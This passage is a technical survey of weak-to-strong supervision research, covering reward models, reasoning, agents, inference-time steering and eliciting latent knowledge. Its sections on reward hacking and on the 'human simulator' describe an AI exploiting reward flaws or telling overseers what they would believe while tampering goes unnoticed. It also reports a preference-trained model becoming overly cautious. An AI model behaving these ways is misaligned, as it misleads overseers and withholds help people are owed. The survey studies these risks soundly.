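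If we count DPO as the strong ceiling, the Instruct student's PGR on Arena-Hard is 129%. But this ceiling is lower than the score of the same model with no further training, so the DPO recipe was probably a poor fit. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate without the length adjustment rose by 20 points, compared with 16 with it, so longer answers may account for part of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues leave open why the change has a larger effect in the strong model. Part of the answer may be that a γ below 1 enlarges it by design. They tested a single model family, so the method may not transfer equally well between others. (The same ratio can also steer a large model while it generates text, with no training of that model.)

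### Optimizing hard against a weakly trained reward model

Burns and colleagues left open whether their reward models would stay reliable if an assistant trained against them. Good accuracy on test pairs wouldn't settle this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that an assistant in training moves towards whatever scores highest, which may include responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the assistant's score keeps rising while its responses get worse.

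A reward model can be accurate on test pairs and still choose bad responses in best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs contain such a response, so the flaw barely affects accuracy. But best-of-10 picks a flawed response about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

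Reward models trained on weak labels may be especially vulnerable to reward hacking, because a mistake copied from the supervisor is consistent and therefore easy to exploit. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, hypothesizes that reward models that are worse at predicting human preferences are more prone to reward hacking. One common defence, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is to use several reward models to estimate how uncertain a score is. This would help less if they were all trained on the same weak labels, since they could all make the same mistake.

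In the closest later test, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The supervisors were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion. A naive Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another, RAIL. A student trained with the confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF had a PGR of 1,537.5% on that dataset, mainly because the supervisor and ceiling were so close. On Anthropic's data, the same student was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor.

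Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels replaces broadly useful features with ones specific to the training data. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the average squared difference between the student's internal features and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of accuracy gains within and across datasets. Even with ANCHOR, though, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.61 points below its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Burns and colleagues had found little benefit from standard regularizers, but they tested students on the same kind of data used in training, where preserving general features may matter less.

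A new dataset is still a milder test of a reward model than optimization, because nobody chose its responses to exploit the model. The WSPO experiments come closer to testing optimization in one respect, since a low γ makes the student optimize strongly for the small model's implicit reward. In the dialogue experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried γ values from 2 down to 0.1 and got better results below 1. But the student trained on a fixed set of responses, so it couldn't search for new ones with undeservedly high rewards. Zhu and colleagues leave using weak models as reward models in reinforcement learning to future work. The debate experiments did use reinforcement learning, but the rewards came from the weakened judge itself, not from a stronger student trained on its labels.

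A direct test could use best-of-*n* sampling to compare three reward models: the weak supervisor, the student trained on its labels, and the strong ceiling. Each would choose from the same responses, with *n* rising from 1 to 1,000 or more, and people or a much better reward model would judge the choices. If the student's choices start getting worse at about the same *n* as the supervisor's, the student's higher accuracy hasn't made it safer to optimize against.

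## Applying the method to reasoning, agents and images

A classifier or reward model gives one judgement per example, but a solution to a mathematics problem has many steps and can reach the right answer even if one of them is wrong. An AI agent, a language model that acts in an environment such as a website, takes a series of actions that depend on one another. If it gets each of ten actions right 95% of the time, it finishes only about 60% of its tasks without a mistake, yet most of the actions in its failed attempts are fine. Student models can often do part of these tasks already, so a trainer needs to know what they would achieve without a supervisor, or after learning from their own outputs.

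### Solutions that two models agree on

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, used Llama2-70B as the student and Llama2-7B, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B as supervisors. They tested on GSM8K's school problems and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They split the training problems in half, as in the basic experiment. The first stage has four steps:

1. The supervisor writes a solution to each question in the student's half.
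2. The student writes its own solutions, with four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt as examples.
3. The researchers keep the questions on which the two final answers match.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the student on the supervisor's solutions to these questions, one on the student's own, and one on both.

On GSM8K they then ran a second round, in which the first two copies wrote the new solutions.

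Agreement between two models is better evidence of a correct answer on math problems than on yes-or-no questions. Two models that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, are right on 69% of the yes-or-no questions they agree on. If the answer can be any number, and two wrong answers match only 5% of the time, they are right on 98% of the questions they agree on. On GSM8K, 88% to 92% of the agreed answers were correct. On MATH, with Llama2-7B as supervisor, only 46% were, so the two models must often have made the same mistake.

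Some of the right answers also came from faulty reasoning. GPT-4o checked a sample of Llama2-7B's agreed solutions to GSM8K problems and judged every step correct in 72.5% of them, although 89.8% of the agreed answers were right. About one in five of the right answers therefore came from a solution with a wrong step.

The table shows the student's accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, after one round of training on different sets of solutions.

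| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | All weak solutions | Agreed weak solutions | All own solutions | Agreed own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 42.9 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 62.3 | 65.4 |

Selecting the supervisor's solutions by agreement helped a great deal. But with the two weakest supervisors, the student did much better when trained on its own solutions, even without selection. Most of the improvement over naive fine-tuning in those cases came from the student itself. With Gemma-2B's examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored 56.5%, and better-chosen examples raised this to 64.1%, above the 60.1% from the whole first stage. The supervisor provided the examples, and without any the student scored only 18%, but four correct solutions written by a person might have worked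 just as well.

### Learning from the supervisor's mistakes

In the second stage, the student that learned from both kinds of solution answers each question ten times. If at least six of the answers match, the researchers treat that answer as correct. Otherwise, they drop the question. Each remaining question yields a preference pair made up of one solution from the supervisor and one from the student. If the supervisor's answer matches the student's majority answer, the supervisor's solution is preferred to a student solution with a different answer. If it doesn't match, a student solution with the majority answer is preferred to the supervisor's.

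In one problem, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor left out the doubling and answered 15, while the student's solutions reached 25. Training on this pair of answers teaches the student to avoid that kind of mistake.

With Gemma-2B as supervisor, DPO on such pairs raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 64.5%. With Mistral-7B, a variant called ORPO brought it to 72.2%, about level with the strong ceiling. The supervisor's solutions clearly contributed in a test with Llama2-7B as the original supervisor. Accuracy stayed at about 62.5% when Yang and colleagues built the pairs from the student's solutions alone, but rose to 66.2% when they included the supervisor's. A student trained only on pairs of its own common and rare answers learns little, because it is already more likely to produce the common ones.

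The results on harder problems are less convincing. On MATH, with Gemma-2B as supervisor, naive fine-tuning gave the student a score of 10.0%, below the supervisor's 11.6%. In the second stage, DPO lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points and ORPO raised them by 1.0 to 2.2, with a standard error of about 1.6 points on the 500 test problems. For a newer student, Llama3-70B, examples in the prompt brought out most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuning added little or did harm. The researchers therefore used OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, with Llama3-8B-Instruct as supervisor. Naive fine-tuning solved 39 of 313 test problems and the full method solved 49, a difference of little more than one standard error.

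### Long reasoning from a small model

Reinforcement learning on verified answers is a common way to improve mathematical reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares their final answers with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. GRPO is a widely used version. Models trained this way tend to write long chains of reasoning, called traces. Training a large model with this method takes a lot of compute.

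*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gave large models this training indirectly. The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models already trained with GRPO, and the students learned by imitating their traces on MATH problems. The table gives the accuracy of one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. OlympiadBench and Minerva are further sets of difficult problems, and AMC consists of 40 problems from a 2023 competition.

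| Student's training | MATH | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| All traces from the 0.5B supervisor | 52.0 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 35.0 |
| All traces from the 1.5B supervisor | 71.2 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Only its traces with wrong answers | 70.2 | 32.4 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| Only its traces with right answers | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 62.5 |
| GRPO on the student itself | 80.2 | 42.4 | 38.2 | 57.5 |

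The paper's best-known figure is that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This is based on the student's 79.0% on MATH, measured from the 1.5B supervisor's 59.0%. But the researchers selected the correct traces using the same known answers that GRPO needs. With all the traces, which is the true weak-to-strong case, the figure is 58%. Because recovery is measured from the supervisor's score, it can also be positive when training makes the student worse. The smallest supervisor scored 32.2%, and its student recovered 41% of the gap on MATH but ended up eight points below its score before training.

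Larger models did better without any selection. A 32B student trained on all of a 14B supervisor's traces rose from 60.4% to 83.6% on MATH, above the supervisor's 80.6%. Its average score over five tests was slightly higher than that of the same model after GRPO.

Training the 7B student on traces with wrong answers improved its performance on MATH almost as much as training it on the unselected set, which suggests that it was mainly learning to work through a problem at length. In one example, its response grew from 307 tokens to 984. A student trained with a 32B supervisor that had not been through reinforcement learning scored 67.2% on MATH, compared with 71.2% for a student trained with the 1.5B supervisor that had.

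However, the untrained student is a low baseline. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, it scored 14.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give its answer in the required format, and training on almost any correctly formatted solutions could have fixed that. Yuan and colleagues compare their students with untrained and GRPO-trained versions, but their main results don't include a student fine-tuned on its own solutions, which would show how much the supervisor added.

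Other researchers have used weak supervisors in reinforcement learning. In *SwS* (2025), the student trains on newly written problems whose reference answers come from a generally weaker model. Since a wrong reference would reward wrong solutions, the method drops problems on which student and supervisor consistently disagree. The student improved further, but this filter also removes problems that the student always gets wrong and the supervisor gets right. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), Qwen3-8B learned from improved solutions that its own base version had written using critiques that contained the true answers. It averaged 65.6%, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO and about 53% before training. As with the selected traces, this gain depends on known answers.

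### Passing on what reinforcement learning changed

Several methods from 2026 pass on the change that reinforcement learning made in a small model, much as WSPO does with preference training. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), imitating the small model's final behaviour would also import the limits of its ability. The paper proposes Direct-OPD, in which the student writes its own solutions. Its reward for each token is the log ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning, which is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if less likely. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) explains that, in practice, Direct-OPD scores several of the student's most probable next tokens, not just the one it chose.

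The student's training requires no answer checking, so it takes less work and can be used where nobody knows the answers. But as with preference training, the ratio only estimates the true reward, as *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) also notes. Unlike a WSPO student, which learns from a fixed set of responses, this student keeps writing new solutions and could drift towards those that the ratio scores too highly.

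*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same ratio to construct a better teacher for the student to imitate. The teacher's probability for each token is proportional to

student's original probability × (small model's probability after / before)<sup>α</sup>.

Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 20% and another 80%, and reinforcement learning doubled the first token's probability in the small model and halved the second's. With α = 1, both products are 0.4, so the new teacher gives each token 50%. In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-4B models provide the ratio and Qwen3-8B is the student. The method in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still relies on verified answers. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say the method uses the small model's change only to rescale the student's ordinary reinforcement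 learning updates.

### Agents that learn from failed attempts

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained in three simulated environments. In WebShop the agent buys products that fit a description, in ScienceWorld it carries out simple experiments, and in AlfWorld it does household tasks. The supervisor was Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, and the student was Llama2-13B.

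The supervisor attempts each training task several times, and the environment scores every finished attempt between 0 and 1. The researchers then merge the attempts into a tree. Attempts share a branch for as long as they take the same actions in similar situations.

Suppose two attempts to buy a concealer in the shade "nutmeg" both find the right product, but only one selects the shade before buying. Comparing the whole attempts would leave it unclear which action mattered, while the tree shows where they diverge. One version of the method forms preference pairs from the better and worse continuations at such points, with failures serving as rejected examples, and trains the student on these pairs with DPO. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs, to find the path with the best average scores, and trains the student to imitate it. In this search,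 failures lower the average scores of the branches that led to them.

The table shows average scores out of 100 and, for two of the environments, success rates in per cent. In AlfWorld, an attempt either succeeds or fails, so the average score is also the success rate.

| Agent | WebShop score | WebShop success | ScienceWorld score | ScienceWorld success | AlfWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
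| Supervisor | 47.1 | 87.0 | 41.2 | 55.5 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 94.0 | 53.6 | 59.2 | 51.5 |
| The same, then its own attempts | 52.0 | 97.5 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
| Student, preference pairs from the tree | 53.2 | 97.0 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| Student, tree search | 56.9 | 99.0 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 96.5 | 56.9 | 63.5 | 59.0 |

The third row is the self-trained baseline, a strong model that learned from its own successes and failures. Tree search beat it by 3.3 to 4.9 points, and preference pairs beat it by 0.5 to 2.3. But the self-trained model learned from ordinary pairs of attempts, so the methods differ in both the source of the attempts and the use of a tree. A tree built from the strong model's own attempts might have done as well or better. In a separate test on AlfWorld with Llama3-8B as the student, randomly paired weak attempts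 raised the score from 59.7 to 60.4, pairs from the tree raised it to 61.9, and tree search raised it to 65.7. This suggests that the tree accounts for much of the gain.

The supervisor's quality also mattered. On WebShop, tree search raised Llama3-8B's score from 60.8 to 63.7 with attempts from Llama2-7B and to 65.3 with attempts from Llama2-13B. In all these experiments, though, the supervisor only made the attempts and the environment scored them, so Ye and colleagues had a correct score for every attempt. An overseer would lack such scores if it were hard to tell whether an agent had done its job properly.

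### Images and robustness

The DINO image models trained on AlexNet's labels in the 2023 experiments have no zero-shot score for comparison. They were pretrained without class names, so the supervisor has to provide at least those. The remaining question is how much weight the student's training should give each label.

*Vision Superalignment* (2024) proposes adaptive confidence distillation, which gives the student's own answer more weight on examples where the student is more confident. The original confidence loss uses the same weight for every example at a given point in training. Suppose the weak teacher, AlexNet, labels two photographs "wolf", one sharp and one blurry. The student gives "husky" a probability of 95% for the sharp photograph and 30% for the blurry one. The adaptive loss relies mostly on the student's answer for the sharp photograph and gives AlexNet's label more weight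 for the blurry one.

This only helps if the student's confidence reliably predicts whether it is right. On the language tasks described earlier, the adaptive loss usually did worse than naive fine-tuning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses the adaptive loss as one of its baselines for both images and text.

Vision-language models connect images with text, so many of them can classify a picture by matching it to written descriptions, with no further training. They are also vulnerable to adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the model's answer. Small changes add up because an image contains so many values, about 150,000 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If each value has a weight of 0.001 in a model's score, shifting every value by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 1.5.

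Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SuperAlignment*, report that standard weak-to-strong training transfers knowledge about ordinary images but typically not robustness to adversarial attacks. They attribute this failure to training data that contains no adversarial images. A student can match every weak label on the original photographs and still change its answer when a photograph is slightly altered, because the loss doesn't penalize that change.

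Dong and colleagues train large models for robustness without correct labels. Because a weak supervisor's guidance is unreliable, their method reweights the training examples and refines the guidance. They report that this works across various vision-language benchmarks. To find out how much of such a gain comes from the supervisor, we would need two baselines. The first is the student's accuracy on adversarial images before training. The second is its accuracy after it learns to give altered images the same answers it gave the originals. This training requires no supervisor, and it could work well for a student that already classifies ordinary images better than its supervisor does.

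## Steering a large model with small ones at inference time

The methods so far all change the strong model's weights. Small models can also guide a large one without changing its weights, by adjusting its output as it is generated or by rewriting its answer afterwards. The small models still provide weak supervision, but they have to run every time someone uses the large model.

### Multiplying by the small models' ratio

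Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combine the next-token probabilities of three models: a large untuned model, a small untuned model, and the same small model after fine-tuning. In this method, emulated fine-tuning, the new probability of each token is proportional to

large model's probability × (small tuned model's probability / small untuned model's probability).

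Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the small untuned model 0.5 and 0.5, and the small tuned model 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.6 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.24 for A and 0.4 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64 for B. Dividing both by their sum, 0.88, gives about 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. Fine-tuning multiplied the small model's odds of B over A by four, and the rule multiplies the large model's odds by the same factor.

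The same ratio serves as a reward in preference training, so multiplying by it amounts to adding the small model's reward to the large model. Strictly, the result should be renormalized so that the probabilities of all possible complete responses add up to 1. That sum is infeasible to compute, so Mitchell and colleagues renormalize at each token instead.

The paper illustrates the method with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model tends to answer with a place, but not the right city. The large untuned model can produce the right city, but it may give his year of birth instead. The ratio favours places over years, and the large model's own probabilities favour the right city over other places.

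Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call the same rule proxy-tuning. They add and subtract logits, which gives the same result after renormalization. An optional setting α raises the ratio to a power, so with α = 2 the probability of B in the example rises to 0.91. On TruthfulQA, answers became more truthful as α increased but were most informative at α = 0.4, perhaps because strong tuning makes a model decline more questions. (*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* trains a student to imitate this combination, so the student can later work without the small models.)

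### How much of the gap the ratio closes

Mitchell and colleagues tested Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of 65 to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. The results are on a scale like PGR, where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned one scores 1. Steering a large pretrained model with a small model's fine-tuning recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy. It recovered less of the gain in helpfulness, which improved more when a large model's fine-tuning steered a small pretrained model.

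The factual accuracy figure depends on GPT-4's fact-checking. In a test on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The researchers re-examined 30 disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Liu and colleagues steered Llama2-70B with two 7B models and report that this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its directly tuned version. The untuned model is a very low baseline because it often fails to respond to the request at all. The last column of the table therefore uses the small tuned model as the baseline, as PGR does. Scores are percentages, and for the two coding tests they give the chance that at least one of ten attempts works.

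| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned directly | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended requests) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 70% |
| GSM8K, general assistant | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | – |
| GSM8K, tuned for the task | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 49% |
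| TriviaQA, tuned for the task | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 95% |
| CodexEval (coding) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 9% |
| DS-1000 (coding) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | −21% |

The method did best on trivia, where the small model only has to show the format of an answer and the large one has learned more facts. It added little or nothing on code. The small coding model had trained on a lot of additional code, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger model's general pretraining adds little to such specialized training. On open TruthfulQA answers, the proxy-tuned model beat the directly tuned one, possibly because direct tuning damages some of a model's knowledge.

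### Searching over partial responses

Multiplying probabilities only works if all three models divide text into the same tokens. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, avoid this requirement by using the ratio to choose between pieces of text that the large model has already written:

1. The large model writes several continuations of each partial response, for example 30 tokens long.
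2. The small models score each extended response by the logarithm of the ratio, added up over all its tokens so far.
3. The search keeps the responses with the highest scores, drops the others and repeats the process until the responses are complete.

Best-of-*n* sampling is the special case in which each piece is a whole response. Shorter pieces let the search abandon a bad start early, if the score of an unfinished response predicts how good the finished one will be. In theory, the score predicts this when the small model is perfectly tuned and also writes the rest of the response. Here the large model writes the rest, so the score is only an estimate.

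The table shows length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The guides were Zephyr-7B, which scored 13.2% by itself, and its version before preference training, which scored 7.5%.

| Large model | Alone | Best-of-*n* | Search | Candidates at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 4 |
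| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 16 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 4 |

Four of the five large models already scored higher than their guides, and all five improved. Best-of-*n* sampling with the same number of candidates provided about two thirds of the average gain, but only about a third with a different pair of guides, from the Tulu 2 family. Multiplying the probabilities, which was possible only for the Llama-2 models, slightly lowered both scores with the Zephyr guides.

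In a simpler test, two 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 guided models with up to 8 billion parameters. Search summarized text nearly as well as direct fine-tuning. Multiplication at its best setting was better than search at writing positive film reviews, in cases where the models' vocabularies allowed multiplication. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a single word can change a review's sentiment, while improving a summary requires changes to longer passages.

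### Small models that rewrite answers

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) have a small model rewrite the large model's finished answer. To train the small model, they collected answers from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators correct them. They first trained it to copy answers unchanged, then to turn original answers into the corrected versions. They argue that correcting an answer takes less ability than writing one from scratch.

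They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied them to 11 models, including GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred the rewritten answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the original. When the 7B corrector rewrote GPT-4's answers to two sets of safety-related questions, it scored 17.5% for helpfulness and 26.9% for harmlessness. If there were no ties, a score of 17.5% would mean that judges preferred the rewritten answer about 59% of the time.

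In the paper's abstract, the average gain in helpfulness across the 11 models is 68.9%, but this figure comes from empathetic conversations and dialogue summaries. On the safety-related questions, the average gain was 21.9%, and in one of the two sets the corrector made three models less helpful. On AlpacaEval 2, the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3%.

GPT-4 also improved without a corrector when Ji and colleagues prompted it to criticize and revise its own answers. It gained 26.6% in helpfulness, which is more than with Aligner, and 15.3% in harmlessness, which is less. Aligner's supervision is not purely weak, because the small model learned from corrections by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and people.

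The rewritten answers can also serve as weak labels. Fine-tuning a 70B model on the 13B corrector's output raised its helpfulness by 8.2% and its harmlessness by 61.6%. Preference training on such corrections sometimes made models safer but much less helpful. DPO reduced a 7B model's helpfulness by 51.3%, which Ji and colleagues attribute to overly cautious answers.

### Access and cost compared with training

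An operator can switch small models off, replace them or change their influence from one request to the next. For example, Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then varied the weight given to each model's ratio without retraining. By contrast, reversing a change to the large model's weights requires a saved copy of the original. Steering with small models requires suitable access to the large model and extra computation for every response.

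| Method | Access to the large model | Shared vocabulary | Extra work at each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | Weights or a fine-tuning service | No | None |
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning | Next-token probabilities | Yes | Two small models run at every token |
| Weak-to-strong search | Repeated samples that continue a given text | No | Several continuations, scored by two small models |
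| Aligner | Finished answers | No | A small model writes a second answer |

Commercial providers may not offer the access that a method needs. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partial response, so Liu and colleagues could steer only one token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer. On questions about recent news, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small tuned model scored only 37.2%. The test favoured the method because the small model had trained on articles retrieved for the same questions.

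Researchers have found ways around mismatched vocabularies. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) describes how to give an existing model another model's vocabulary without retraining it. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes several methods that convert the models' probabilities to a shared vocabulary during generation.

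If computation is proportional to parameter count, running two 7B models alongside a larger one adds about 20% to the computation of a 70B model and more than doubles that of a 13B model. Liu and colleagues measured somewhat larger slowdowns, about 1.5 times for 70B and 2.4 times for 13B, mainly because they ran the models one after another. When they ran the models in parallel on three processors in a pilot test, the combination took about as long as a directly tuned model.

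Mitchell and colleagues increased the speed on one dataset from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, without changing the output, by letting the small tuned model propose several tokens that the other models then checked together. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that a small model can steer a much larger one well by intervening at only some tokens. The small model estimates how good each candidate token is.

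Training the large model takes less computation than steering it only if the model will write enough text. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as generation. Fine-tuning a 70B model instead of a 7B model on 100 million tokens therefore takes as much extra computation as running two 7B guides for about 1.35 billion generated tokens, or 2.7 million responses of 500 tokens. Weak-to-strong search with four candidates reaches the same amount of extra computation after only about 140,000 responses, because the large model writes four times as much text. These methods therefore suit a trial or a small number of requests better than a heavily used service.

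### Problems the small models cannot solve

The ratio depends only on the small models. If fine-tuning taught the small model to answer politely or show its working, the ratio can transfer that behaviour while the large model supplies the content. When the next token depends on the solution to a problem the small model can't solve, fine-tuning may leave its preference between the candidates unchanged. The ratio is then the same for all of them, and the large model's choice doesn't change. But if fine-tuning has made the small model favour a wrong answer, the ratio shifts probability from the right answer towards the wrong one. In the example with tokens A and B, the large model would need to give A a probability of more than 80% for A to remain the preferred token after the ratio is applied.

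A student trained on many weak labels can average out random errors. With steering, a small model's mistake on a question directly affects the answer to that question, with no other examples to outweigh it.

Steering can nevertheless help a large model solve some math problems that the small model gets wrong. Llama2-70B solved 53.9% of the GSM8K problems when steered by a small model tuned for the task, which solved only 40.6% by itself. The steered model therefore solved at least 13% of the problems where the small one had failed, counted as a share of the whole set. Tuning Llama2-70B directly still gave a score 14 points higher than steering it. In the general assistant version, the small model influenced the approach to a problem more than the arithmetic. Proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up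 a calculation, but by only 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses this kind of influence to make a large model reason at length. Guidance from a 1.5B reasoning model improved Qwen2.5-32B's performance on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks by a relative 21.5%, or 24.2% when the guide was trained to correct the large model's errors. A score of 40 would therefore rise to about 49 or 50. The guide had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so its guidance reflects more than a 1.5B model could have learned alone. It is less clear whether weak-to-strong search can help a large model reach correct answers, because Zhou and colleagues tested it on preferences and not on tasks with correct answers.

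A correction model has to recognize a mistake before it can fix it. On TruthfulQA, the three Aligner correctors improved the reliability of Alpaca-7B's answers by 10.0% to 16.9%, but worsened that of GPT-4's by 0.2% to 1.2%. The same correctors made GPT-4's answers more helpful and less harmful, so they could improve a stronger model's manner even though they couldn't correct its facts.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) is designed to rely less on the small model's ability. The small model checks each sentence as the large model writes it, and the large model continues from the corrected text. If the small model fixes one wrong step in a solution, the large model can work out the rest, but the small model still has to detect the error.

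## Checking whether the student learned the task or the supervisor

A student trained on weak labels can learn to give either the right answer or the answer its supervisor would give. These differ only when the supervisor is wrong. A student that beats its supervisor must have done more than imitate it, but it may still repeat many of the supervisor's mistakes, and its test score doesn't show how many.

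### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera would show under each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly the model must have taken the tampering into account. The owner would like to get that information by asking the model whether the diamond is still there.

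To make this possible, the trainer adds a "reporter", a second output that uses the prediction model's internal computations to answer questions. People can supply answers only for simple cases, where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit these answers:

- The direct translator converts what the prediction model has worked out about the vault into an answer that people can understand.
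- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters give the same answers in the simple cases, so their loss on the labels is the same. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. Likewise, the copying rule fitted the weak labels for the film reviews better than the true rule did.

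This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible model on which it would fail, and they don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. Penalizing the simulator directly is also difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers change with the prediction model's internal state or are hard to predict. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the situations that would fit what a person can see. Its answers vary but contain no information about tampering.

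### Agreement where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong

Weak-to-strong experiments can measure imitation because the experimenter has the correct answers. The basic quantity is agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that the student repeats, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. Then

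agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*c*,

and on yes-or-no questions

student's accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

Two students with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they copy the supervisor. In this invented example, the supervisor is right 70% of the time.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the supervisor's right answers (*r*) | 95% | 86% |
| Repeats its wrong answers (*c*) | 60% | 39% |
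| Agreement | 84.5% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Copied mistakes, as a share of all questions | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| New mistakes, as a share of all questions | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Both students have the same PGR, but student A shares most of its mistakes with its supervisor, while student B makes nearly as many mistakes of its own as it shares with its supervisor. A second supervisor with different weaknesses might help student A more, while student B might need a better training method.

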